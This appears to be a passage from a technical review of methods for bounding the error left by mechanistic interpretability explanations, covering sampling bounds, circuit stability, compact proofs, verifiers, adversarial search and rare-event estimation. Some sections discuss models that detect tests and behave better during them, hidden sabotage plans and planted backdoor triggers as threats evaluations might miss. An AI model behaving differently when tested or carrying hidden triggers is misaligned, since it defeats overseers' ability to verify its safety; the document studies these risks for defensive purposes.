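Suppose every test scores 0 and the researcher wants to rule out a mean of 0.1. Asiaee limits $\lambda_t$ to between −1/2 and 1/2. A bet of −1/2 multiplies the money by 1.05 after each test, so the money passes 20 after 62 tests. The Hoeffding sequence needs 889 tests.

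### Hunting for failures

A tester who has found one failure will want to try similar interventions. Failures then turn up more often than they would under $\Pi$, and the plain average no longer estimates $\theta$. Asiaee corrects for this with weights. The tester draws interventions from a mixture

$$q = (1-\alpha)\,\Pi + \alpha\,\tilde q$$

where $\tilde q$ is the tester's current guess about where failures are, and multiplies each score by $\Pi(I)/q(I)$. Say that one kind of intervention makes up 1% of $\Pi$, and the tester sets $\alpha = 0.3$ and points $\tilde q$ entirely at that kind. It then makes up 30.7% of the tests, but each of those scores counts for only $0.01/0.307$, or 0.033. The other scores count for 1.43. The expected average is still $\theta$, so the claim stays the same even if the tester changes $\tilde q$ after every test. Asiaee's proof assumes that the prompts still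 come from $\mathcal{D}$, so this version helps testers look for harmful interventions but not for harmful prompts.

In Asiaee's trials, hunting for failures didn't save any tests on average. Plain random sampling took a median of 88 tests to show that a poor simplification of a network had a fidelity below 0.70, while a sampler that learned from earlier failures took 118. Certifying that a good simplification had a fidelity above 0.90 took 1,217 tests with random sampling and 3,800 with the sampler that learned. However, the poor simplification failed on almost half of the tests, so failures were easy to find by random sampling. Hunting should be more useful when failures are rare and the tester has a good idea of where to look.

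### Results on two small networks

Asiaee first applied the method to a network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. The simplified versions kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test replaced some of these units' values with their values on another image, in both the original network and a simplified one, and checked whether the two networks still predicted the same digit. Fidelity is the share of tests on which they agreed.

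When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, a version that merged units had a fidelity of 98.4%. Certifying a fidelity of at least 95% took 342 tests with the betting method and 9,849 with Hoeffding's inequality. A version that dropped the least variable units had a fidelity of 99.0%, and certifying at least 90% took 64 tests with betting and 1,141 with Hoeffding.

The second experiment used GPT-2 Small on a task called indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Asiaee ran the model on corrupted prompts, restored a circuit's attention heads to their values on the original prompt, and measured how much of the preference for the right name came back. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered 96–97% of it on average. After 2,000 tests, the half-width was about 0.070 with Hoeffding and 0.005 with betting.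 For the 13-head circuit, certifying a recovery of at least 90% took 1,875 tests with Hoeffding and 102 with betting. Asiaee reports that certification took 10 to 30 times fewer tests with betting.

The reduction in tests depends on the scores being consistent and on clipping them to the range from 0 to 1. If a patch pushes the model strongly towards the wrong name, the test scores 0, the same as if the patch had done nothing. Clipping prevents the extreme scores that distorted the averages in the AI Safety Camp study, but it also hides how badly the circuit did on prompts that would otherwise have scored below 0.

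### A small average can hide a large effect

A mean effect of 0.001 could be a tiny effect on every prompt or a complete change of behaviour on one prompt in 1,000. For scores between 0 and 1, a bound on the mean gives only a weak limit on large effects:

$$P(Y \ge t) \le \theta / t$$

If the mean is at most 0.01, effects of 0.5 or more could still occur on 2% of prompts. The sample may also miss the large effects altogether. If removing the error term changes the behaviour completely on one prompt in 100,000, a sample of 18,400 has an 83% chance of containing no such prompt.

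It is better to count rare failures directly. If a proportion $p$ of tests would fail, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so 3,000 tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million tests, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails.

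Betting cannot reduce the number of tests needed. After a test without a failure, the largest bet that never leaves the gambler in debt multiplies the money by $1/(1-m)$, which gives the same $3/n$. Bounding the failure rate at one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure, or 30 billion tokens if each test is a coding session of 10,000 tokens. At that failure rate, a model that handles ten million sessions a day would still fail about ten times a day. A developer who needs a lower rate has to estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling.

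Circuits can fail much worse on some prompts than on average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested a published GPT-2 circuit for the indirect object task by keeping only the circuit's connections and replacing all the others with values from corrupted prompts. Across a million pairs of prompts, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's averaged 5.15, with a maximum of 14.64. If the model were certain of the next word, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of about 1 in 170, and 14.64 would mean about 1 in 2 million.

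Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary sentences but become active in sentences like these. An error term that matters only in rare contexts would produce the same pattern. The circuit for completing a range of years did not show this problem. Its maximum was 5.31, and its top prediction matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

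Asiaee's circuits did well on the same task partly because the score was more lenient. It compared only the two names and left out the model's other predictions. A circuit with a certified average on one measure can therefore still have serious failures on another.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also show how to bound a high percentile of the error instead of its mean. With 1,049 independent tests, the 99.5th percentile of the sample is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. For the 99.9th percentile at 99.9% confidence, they need 31,236 tests. Their million pairs combined 1,000 original prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, so for this purpose they count them as only 1,000 independent samples. The same caution applies to a developer who turns a few hundred templates into a million prompts.

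### Problems that more tests don't solve

All of these bounds apply only to inputs from $\mathcal{D}$. If a share $s$ of the prompts in deployment are of a kind that $\mathcal{D}$ doesn't contain, the overall failure rate could be as high as

$$(1-s)\,\theta + s$$

If $s$ is 1%, no number of tests can bring the bound below 1%. Attackers make this worse because they may choose prompts that a random sample would almost never include.

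The bounds also assume that the model computes the same way in tests as in deployment. If it detects tests and behaves better during them, three million tests without a failure put a bound only on how often it fails when it detects a test. Replaying real prompts from deployment logs helps, because the model receives exactly the input it received in use. This works less well for long sessions with tools. Once an intervention changes one of the model's actions, the log no longer shows what would have happened next, so the testers have to simulate it, and the model might detect the simulation.

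The choice of $\Pi$ can matter more than the number of tests. The merged MNIST network agreed with the original on 98.4% of tests when 10% of the units were swapped, but on only 55.9% when half were. With half the units swapped, no version that had lost units could be certified at 90%. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, and says that the method doesn't show whether the chosen score captures the right notion of a mechanism.

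For error terms, the obvious choice of $\Pi$ is their distribution over random prompts, but this may be a poor choice because it can miss rare values that matter. In the earlier example, a behaviour occurs whenever $f + e \ge 1$. If $e$ equals 1 on only one prompt in a million, a tester who samples replacements from this $\Pi$ will almost never insert that value. The measured effect will be close to zero, with a narrow interval around it, even though $e = 1$ triggers the behaviour every time.

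### Do researchers find the same circuit twice?

The discussion so far has treated the circuit as fixed, but researchers use data to choose it. If they test the chosen circuit on fresh prompts, the bound is valid however they chose it. A claim that these parts cause the behaviour is less certain, because the researchers might have chosen different parts with another sample of prompts.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much this happens in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They resampled each set of prompts 100 times, with replacement, and used a method based on integrated gradients to search for a circuit each time. On average, two circuits had 56% of their combined connections in common, compared with 79–80% when the prompts were newly generated or paraphrased. For circuits of equal size, 56% means about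 72 of every 100 connections were shared.

Some of the variation is in the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of individual connections in GPT-2 exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With a faster gradient estimate, the standard deviation was larger than the mean. The circuits also depended on choices of method, and on one task, changing two settings left almost no overlap between them. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 80% over at least 100 resamplings.

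*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that several methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. A developer should therefore run the same test on a random network as a control.

However, different circuits can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a word from earlier in a sequence, and varied how common the words were. Even with equally common words, repeated searches found circuits that overlapped by only 39–80%, depending on the model. But in the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Removing any one of the 75 circuits cut the model's accuracy to less than 0.5%.

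This is encouraging for safety arguments, because a claim that removing a circuit stops a behaviour can hold even if the exact list of parts is partly arbitrary. But it may not hold for every circuit. The circuits that Méloux and colleagues found by resampling gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs. They were also much smaller, with 3 to 33 connections in one of the Llama models, compared with hundreds or thousands in the copying study.

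### What Certified Circuits certifies

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this instability by keeping only the parts that a search finds consistently. They run the search 1,000 times, each time deleting each example from the dataset with probability $p_{\text{del}}$. If the search includes a part in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, by a statistically reliable margin, they add that part to the circuit. If the search leaves it out just as consistently, they certify it as outside the circuit. They leave out the remaining parts too, but without certifying them either way.

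Changing $r$ examples can affect a run only if at least one of them survives the deletion, which has probability $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. The change can therefore shift the share of runs that include a part by at most this amount, and the majority stays the same as long as

$$\tau - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}$$

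For image classifiers, with 50 images per class, $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, this gives $r = 1$, so the guarantee covers a change to a single image. For GPT-2 Small, with 100 prompts per task, $r$ ranged from 8 to 59. The largest value requires a deletion probability of 0.99, which leaves each run with an average of one prompt.

The guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, decisions about which parts belong to the circuit stay the same after any $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset. Strictly, the proof shows only that a certified part would still win a majority vote. Its share of the vote on the edited dataset could fall below $\tau$, and the method would then drop it from the circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead proves that a fixed circuit stays close to the model on every input within a small distance of chosen examples.

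Anani and colleagues don't certify that the circuit behaves like the model. In one of their experiments, on photographs selected because they fool image classifiers, the certified circuits named the right class 94% of the time, while the full network did so 7% of the time. They tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always named that class would have scored 100%. Circuits that are right where the network is wrong may be useful, but they don't explain what the network does.

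The voting also tends to exclude parts that matter only in rare cases. If a part affects just two of 100 prompts, most runs will delete both prompts, and the search will tend to leave that part out. Anani and colleagues regard unstable parts as mostly spurious. Some of their examples support this, such as units that responded to wrists in a circuit for digital watches. But the parts of GPT-2 that seem to become active for kisses and necklaces would probably be excluded as well.

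## Can the effect be bounded for every value the error term might take?

Random sampling will almost never find an error value that occurs on one prompt in a million. A worst-case bound covers every value in a stated range, whether or not any test prompt produces it. However, it is hard to get a bound small enough to be useful.

### How far later layers can amplify an error

Let $m(a)$ be the model's score for some behaviour, as a function of the activation $a$ at one layer and token position. If $L$ is the fastest rate at which $m$ can change as $a$ moves, then removing the error term changes the score by at most

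$$|m(a) - m(\hat a)| \le L\,\|e\|$$

where $\|e\|$ is the length of the error. The bound holds for every error of that length, in any direction.

In the worked example, the neuron $\text{ReLU}(a_1 - a_3 - 2)$ has $L = \sqrt 2$, and the error $(1, 0, -1)$ also has length $\sqrt 2$, so the bound is 2. The actual change is 1. For the neuron $\text{ReLU}(a_2 - 5)$, the bound is $\sqrt 2$ even though the error has no effect. The bound is too large here because it depends on the error's length but not its direction.

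Real dictionaries leave much longer errors. If a dictionary leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, the typical length of the error is $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 45%, of the activation's typical distance from its mean. Suppose that distance is 100, which makes the error's length 45, and the model refuses a harmful request by a margin of 4 logits. The bound guarantees that the model will still refuse only if $L$ is below 4/45, or about 0.09.

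A useful model can hardly have such a small $L$, because it has to respond to small changes in meaning. Suppose that changing one word makes the request harmless, and that this change moves the activation by 20 and the score by 8. Then $L$ is at least 8/20, or 0.4, and the bound is at least 18, more than four times the margin. To get the bound below 4, the dictionary's error would have to be shorter than 10, which means leaving less than 1% of the variance unexplained.

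That calculation requires the smallest valid $L$, which is usually too hard to compute for a deep network. An easy substitute is to multiply together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change. If that factor is 1.5 for each of 20 remaining layers, the product is about 3,300. No real change is likely to grow that much, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. With $L$ at 3,300, the unexplained variance would have to be below about one part in 7 billion.

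The bound also needs a limit on the error's length for every activation, but the unexplained variance is only an average. A developer can measure the length of each error while the model runs and flag unusually long ones. But flagging is useful only if most errors are short enough to pass, and with these numbers almost none would pass.

### Compact proofs

A tighter bound has to use what researchers know about how the model works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Each model had one layer, a single attention head and no MLP, and its task was to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 such models, which averaged 99.92% accuracy, and tried to prove lower bounds on their accuracy.

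The simplest proof is to run the model on all 16.8 million possible sequences. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations, a number that grows exponentially with sequence length. A shorter proof must show why some sequences don't have to be checked.

Gross and colleagues found this reason by reverse-engineering the models. The attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They also proved that, for this architecture, a model that is right on certain simplified sequences with at most three distinct numbers is also right on the full sequence, so the proof only has to check the simplified sequences in their worst order. It takes about $2^{25}$ operations, 4 million times fewer than the exhaustive check, and guarantees an average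 accuracy of 95.3%.

Pessimal ablation is a worst-case way to bound the effect of the parts of a model that remain unexplained. It replaces such a part with whichever of its possible values reduces the model's accuracy most, rather than with zero or the part's average. If the model still gives the right answer, no value the part could take would make the model wrong on that input. Someone making a safety argument would want this guarantee for the error term.

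The cost of assuming the worst shows up in the shorter proofs:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check simplified sequences | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately, keeping related terms together | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Bound the parts separately, without doing so | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

Bounding the parts of a model separately can give a much looser bound than bounding their sum. Suppose two parts both depend on the same token. For one token they contribute +5 and −3 to the correct answer, and for another −3 and +5, so the total is always 2. A proof that takes the worst value of each part separately gets −6, which no input can produce. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the part of one term that depends on the shared token into the other term before taking the worst case. This raised the guaranteed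 accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

The trick works only where researchers know what the parts have in common. The attention scores in these models come from multiplying several matrices, and the product is very simple, with its largest component about 620 times as strong as the next. When Gross and colleagues simplified the finished product, the leftover was small. When they simplified each matrix first and assumed that the leftovers combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed nothing. They call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. In practice, such errors mostly don't build up in a real network, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why.

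Dictionary errors are structureless in this sense, and a language model has one at every layer and token position. A worst-case proof would have to cover the case where all of them push in the same harmful direction at once.

Even the good proofs are weak by the standards of a safety case. A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% allows a failure rate of 4.7%, almost 60 times the real rate, and a developer worried about rare sabotage might need a guarantee of at most one failure in a million. However, the method can also test explanations. Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for models whose attention scores were closer to the simple form that the explanation assumes. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity, and lists papers led by Wu (2024) and Jaburi (2025) as later work on it. A dictionary that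 explains a model well should make some proof about the model shorter.

### Certifying every patched value in a region

A proof can be automated if the claim is narrow enough. Programs called verifiers check whether a neural network's output stays within given limits for every input in a given region. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* applies a verifier to circuits. Besides the guarantee for small changes to the input, described in the section on statistical bounds, it gives a guarantee about the parts outside the circuit, which is closer to what bounding an error term requires.

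Take an example $x$ and a region $Z$ of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given image by at most a small amount per pixel. A circuit $C$ is patching-robust if

$$\|f_C(x \mid \bar C = \alpha) - f_G(x)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in \mathcal{H}_{\bar C}(Z)$$

Here $f_G(x)$ is the full network's output, and $f_C(x \mid \bar C = \alpha)$ is the output when everything outside the circuit is set to $\alpha$. The set $\mathcal{H}_{\bar C}(Z)$ contains all the values that the parts outside the circuit take on inputs in $Z$. This is resampling ablation with every value in this set instead of a random sample.

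A verifier normally handles one network with one input, so the method joins two networks together:

1. The full network processes an input $z$, which can be anywhere in $Z$.
2. A copy of the network processes the fixed example $x$.
3. In the copy, the parts outside the circuit take their values from the first network's run on $z$.
4. The verifier calculates limits on the copy's output over all possible $z$ and checks that it stays within $\delta$ of the full network's output on $x$.

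The verifier, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits for the values at each layer and passes them on to the next, rather than trying each $z$ in turn. These limits can be wider than the real range, so the verifier may fail to certify a good circuit, but the guarantee holds for any circuit it does certify.

The experiments used small image classifiers, including one for handwritten digits and one for traffic signs. Only 33–63% of the circuits found by zero or mean patching passed the check, depending on the dataset and the kind of patching. When the search used the verifier, all the circuits it found passed, and they were about the same size. This search took 3 to 90 minutes per circuit, compared with less than a second for ordinary patching.

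If the method were applied to a dictionary, the readable features would be the circuit and the error term would be the rest. This would address the behaviour that occurs whenever $f + e \ge 1$, because a verifier that covers every $e$ from 0 to 1 would not certify that the error term is harmless.

Choosing a region is harder for text than for images. A picture of a stop sign still shows a stop sign after its pixels change slightly, but a word's vector usually matches no word after it moves slightly. A region small enough for the verifier to handle might therefore contain only one real sentence. The developer could instead define the region by the error's length, but the verifier would then have to cover error vectors that no text produces. Later layers would process some of these as they would a real change of content, and the certificate would fail for the same reason as the amplification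 bound.

Model size is an even greater obstacle. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* states that verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models. The digit circuits contained about 17 neurons, and the largest circuits contained about 65 convolutional filters (units that detect a pattern anywhere in an image).

### Searching for the worst case

For larger models, researchers can search for the worst case without proving that they have found it. If the search finds an error value with a large effect, the true worst case is at least that bad. A proof gives an upper limit on the effect, and the gap between the two is how much is still uncertain.

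Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did a simple search of this kind in their adversarial tests of GPT-2 circuits. Besides the failures on romantic objects, they found a failure in a previously identified circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer model without MLPs. In seven of the ten worst cases, the values for the parts outside the circuit came from the same prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit then predicted "file" even though the word did not appear in the prompt it was supposed to complete. So the parts that the explanation treated as irrelevant could supply a wrong answer.

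For the circuit that completes a range of years, the worst cases were easy to predict. They combined a starting year such as 94, which allows few completions, with replacement values from a prompt with the year 01, which allows almost all of them. A developer would hope for this result, because a predictable worst case suggests that the explanation has left out little of importance. But the search covered only sentences built from fixed templates, and the template with the romantic objects had only eight objects to choose from.

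A stronger search would use gradients to choose the replacement values. For an error term, the researcher would start from a real error vector and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the dangerous score fastest, while keeping its length within some limit. The result depends on how long the search runs, as experiments on a different kind of decomposition show.

### Making the leftover removable

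Ordinary dictionary training makes the error term short, without requiring that the model work when part of it is missing. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey build that requirement into a method that they introduced in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). They split the model's weights instead of its activations, and write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices called subcomponents. For each input, a small extra network predicts how important each subcomponent is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $g_c$ is the predicted importance of subcomponent $c$, they multiply that subcomponent by

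$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 keeps its full strength, and one with importance 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. Training keeps the model's output the same under these random changes while pushing as many importances as possible towards zero. The method's predecessor, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, instead used attribution scores to pick the components that mattered.

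Testing random mixtures is much stricter than removing all the unimportant parts together. Suppose one part adds 2 to a score and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so an ordinary faithfulness test would count both as irrelevant. The new test would detect the change of 2 that occurs when only one is removed.

In the first experiments, the method recovered the known mechanisms of toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied an improved version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, of which about 205 mattered at an average token. A leftover matrix, equivalent to an error term, held the part of each weight matrix that the subcomponents failed to capture. The method fixes the leftover's importance at zero on every input, so training requires the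 model to work with any amount of it present.

Random mixtures alone are a weak test, because with nearly 9,800 unimportant subcomponents there are more than $2^{9{,}700}$ ways to switch them on or off. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added an adversary that uses gradients to find the mixture that changes the output most. They then tested the finished decomposition against adversaries that searched for longer. The KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's rose steeply:

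| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the original model were certain of the next word, a divergence of 0.83 would mean the altered model gave that word a probability of 44%. At 40.2, the probability would be practically zero. A developer who stopped the search after 20 steps would greatly underestimate the worst case.

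The adversarial test also showed that some explanations included too few subcomponents. After the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket. When the researchers removed unimportant parts in the ordinary way, 14 subcomponents were enough to reproduce this prediction, but the same 14 failed completely when the adversary controlled the other parts. For a similar prediction two tokens earlier, an explanation chosen to withstand an adversary needed 162 subcomponents.

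It is unclear how much robustness a good explanation needs. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an adversary with enough time can combine many tiny amounts of random interference from circuits that are not really in use. A decomposition that withstood such an adversary might have to count nearly everything as important. They suggest requiring robustness only to changes researchers would realistically make.

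They give a reason to keep the requirement. A decomposition could have a separate component for every training example, each built to give the right output on its own example. It would pass any test that removes all the unused components together, but it would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about the model. It would fail a stricter test that can leave some of the unused components in place. If a decomposition passes the stricter test, researchers can combine the parts that matter on two prompts, and the combination will still work on both. A safety case needs this property to get from explanations of single prompts to a claim about the whole model.

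The failure at 320 steps shows that subcomponents with an importance of zero can have large effects. It doesn't show that the model itself can misbehave, because a deployed model always runs with all its weights at full strength and never with an adversarial mixture of weakened subcomponents.

The decomposition also loses a good deal of performance. With only the subcomponents whose importance was above zero, the model predicted text about as well as it had 12% of the way through training. The decomposition replaces much more of the model than a dictionary at one layer does, but most of what the model learned still depends on the parts left out.

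### Heuristic arguments

Worst-case methods give loose bounds because they have to allow for coincidences that would almost never happen. If 100 error terms can each change a score by up to 0.1, the worst case is a change of 10. If the errors are unrelated and each is equally likely to raise or lower the score, the typical change is at most about 1.

A heuristic argument uses this kind of reasoning openly. It resembles a proof, but it treats two quantities as independent until somebody finds a reason not to, whereas a proof would need to rule out every possible connection between them. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the idea, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, has built its research around it.

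The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an output that is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to find a catastrophe, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million runs.

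The estimate is accurate only if the three conditions are independent. If a model with a hidden plan tends to meet all three at once, the real probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A heuristic argument is therefore most likely to fail when the model's structure contains something nobody has noticed, as in a case of deliberate sabotage.

ARC hopes to deal with the error term by finding complete explanations that nobody would have to read. An explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm could use it to calculate probabilities. This would remove the distinction between readable features and an error term, because the algorithm could use both. It would also produce an estimate instead of a bound, so a developer would need evidence that such estimates are reliable for models like theirs.

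ARC's standard for success is that, for any network, some explanation should let an algorithm estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same computing time. A stronger version adds that finding the explanation should take no longer than training the network. If that were possible, making a network safe would at most roughly double the training time. ARC conjectures that explanations will do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

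The clearest result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies MLPs with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Its algorithm starts with a description of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. It tracks averages, correlations and some more complicated statistics of the same kind. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions had about 10 to 100 times less squared error than sampling for the same amount of computation.

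The advantage was greater for rare events. With about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around 2 in a million with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no such events. The algorithm still did better than the alternatives for probabilities of about 2 in 100 million.

A real model is harder because training creates structure that a calculation based on randomness will miss. Even for random networks, the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling when the network had eight hidden layers of this width. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and trained networks to the much harder inductive step. In August 2026, ARC's returning executive director wrote in *Returning to ARC* that nobody can yet analyse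 how a model such as GPT-5.6 works and predict from that how often it will solve simple maths problems. The post gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### Estimating rare outputs of trained models

Less ambitious methods already work on small trained transformers. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate how often a model would choose a particular unlikely token. One group searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate to account for the search. Another fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to rare ones. Both did better than plain sampling, and the search did better than the extrapolation.

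Two years later, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examined probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, in models with one, two and four layers. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero, which a developer could easily mistake for evidence of safety.

The best of the earlier extrapolation methods never returned zero, because it makes a million artificial activations by recombining parts of 1,000 real ones. It splits each real activation into a component that favours the target token and a remainder, then pairs every component with every remainder. This treats the two parts as independent. When they aren't, the estimate is wrong, and in practice it was usually too high.

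Parulekar and Liu propose an algorithm that approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with a population of typical activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, and makes varied copies of them. It then repeats this with a higher threshold each round and multiplies together the fractions kept. If one in ten is kept in each of seven rounds, the estimate is one in 10 million. The new method had less bias than the old one and was more accurate in the one- and four-layer models, while the two were nearly tied in the two-layer model. But when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the old method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer would probably prefer overestimates when the risk is catastrophic.

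Neither method's estimates are guaranteed to be accurate. The staged method samples from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, and it is unbiased only if that distribution is accurate at the extremes. A mechanism that is inactive on ordinary text, as a hidden trigger would be, does not show up in the data used for the fit.

### Which methods reach which models

The methods give up either certainty or size:

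| Method | Main assumption | What it provides | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification bound | A limit on the error's length and a valid $L$ | A guarantee for every error up to that length | Any size in principle, but usually too loose to use |
| Compact proofs (Gross and colleagues) | A stated input distribution | A guaranteed minimum for average accuracy | One-layer transformer without MLPs |
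| Certified patching (*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*) | The region contains the values that matter | A guarantee for every value in the region | Small image classifiers |
| Adversarial circuit evaluation (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso) | The tested prompts include the worst cases | Examples of failure, but no guarantee if it finds none | GPT-2 Small |
| Parameter decomposition (Bushnaq and colleagues) | The adversary in training is strong enough | Parts that are removable in most mixtures | Language model with 67 million parameters |
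| Analytic estimation (Wu and colleagues) | Random weights and a known input distribution | An estimate with a proven average error, for some networks | Random MLPs with 256 neurons per layer |
| Rare-event estimation (Parulekar and Liu) | The fitted distribution is right about extremes | An estimate without a guarantee | Four-layer transformers |

Adversarial search is the only one of these that a developer could use today on the error term of a model as large as those companies deploy, with much hope of learning something. It requires only running the model and computing gradients. The developer can also test the search by training model organisms with hidden triggers that act through the error term and counting how many of the triggers it finds. This would give a rough value for $s$, the chance that a search succeeds if there is something to find. The estimate would be too high if a real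 trigger were harder to find than the planted ones, so other teams should design the triggers without knowing how the search works.

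## How complete must an explanation be?

Nobody can yet prove that the error term of a large model is harmless. A developer might instead try to shrink it until it no longer matters, by training better dictionaries and labelling more of their features. The developer then has to decide how complete the explanation must be.

Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris, Neel Nanda and Oliver Habryka debated this question in December 2023 in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue on the forum LessWrong, which Habryka runs. Greenblatt and Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, argued for a very high standard. Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, was more optimistic.

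### Why explaining 90% may explain nothing dangerous

Researchers often measure completeness by the loss recovered. They replace part of the model with their explanation of it, such as a dictionary's reconstruction, and measure the model's prediction loss $L_{\text{expl}}$. They also measure the loss $L_{\text{abl}}$ after ablating the same part. If the intact model has loss $L_{\text{model}}$, the score is

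$$R = \frac{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{expl}}}{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

A score of 100% means the explanation works as well as the original part, and 0% means it works no better than ablation. Barez and colleagues note that the score can also fall outside this range.

Shlegeris objected that explanations get high scores too easily, because the ablated model used as the baseline performs so badly. Most of the improvement over it comes from abilities that weak models also have, such as basic grammar. Starting from mean ablation, even GPT-2 Small gets most of the way to the performance of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. An explanation could therefore score well without covering any of the abilities that GPT-4 has and GPT-2 lacks, which probably include the dangerous ones.

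Greenblatt roughly estimated that an explanation must recover at least 98% or so of GPT-4's advantage over a simple baseline to perform better than GPT-3.5, the previous model. The baseline predicts each token from its overall frequency or from the token before it. An explanation that recovers 90% might therefore cover only things that were never a safety concern. It might also cover some of what is new in GPT-4, but we can't tell from the score.

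Suppose the baseline has a loss of 7, a weak model 2.1 and a strong model 2.0. The weak model recovers $(7 - 2.1)/(7 - 2.0)$, or 98%, of the strong model's advantage over the baseline. An explanation that recovers 90% has a loss of 2.5, so it predicts text much worse than the weak model does.

Nanda suggested measuring how much of the gap between the two models an explanation covers. If the weak model recovers a share $w$, the explanation covers

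$$\frac{R - w}{1 - w}$$

of the gap. With $w$ at 98%, an explanation that recovers 99% covers half of the gap, and one that recovers 99.9% covers 95%. Shlegeris replied that this only rescales the old measure and that someone still has to decide how high the score should be.

Greenblatt put the figure for large models at about 99%, based on what he called napkin math. Nanda doubted that interpretability needs anything like 99% to be useful, but he thought enumerative safety would need about 99.9%. Enumerative safety means listing all of a model's features to rule out a deceptive one, and Nanda was fairly pessimistic about it.

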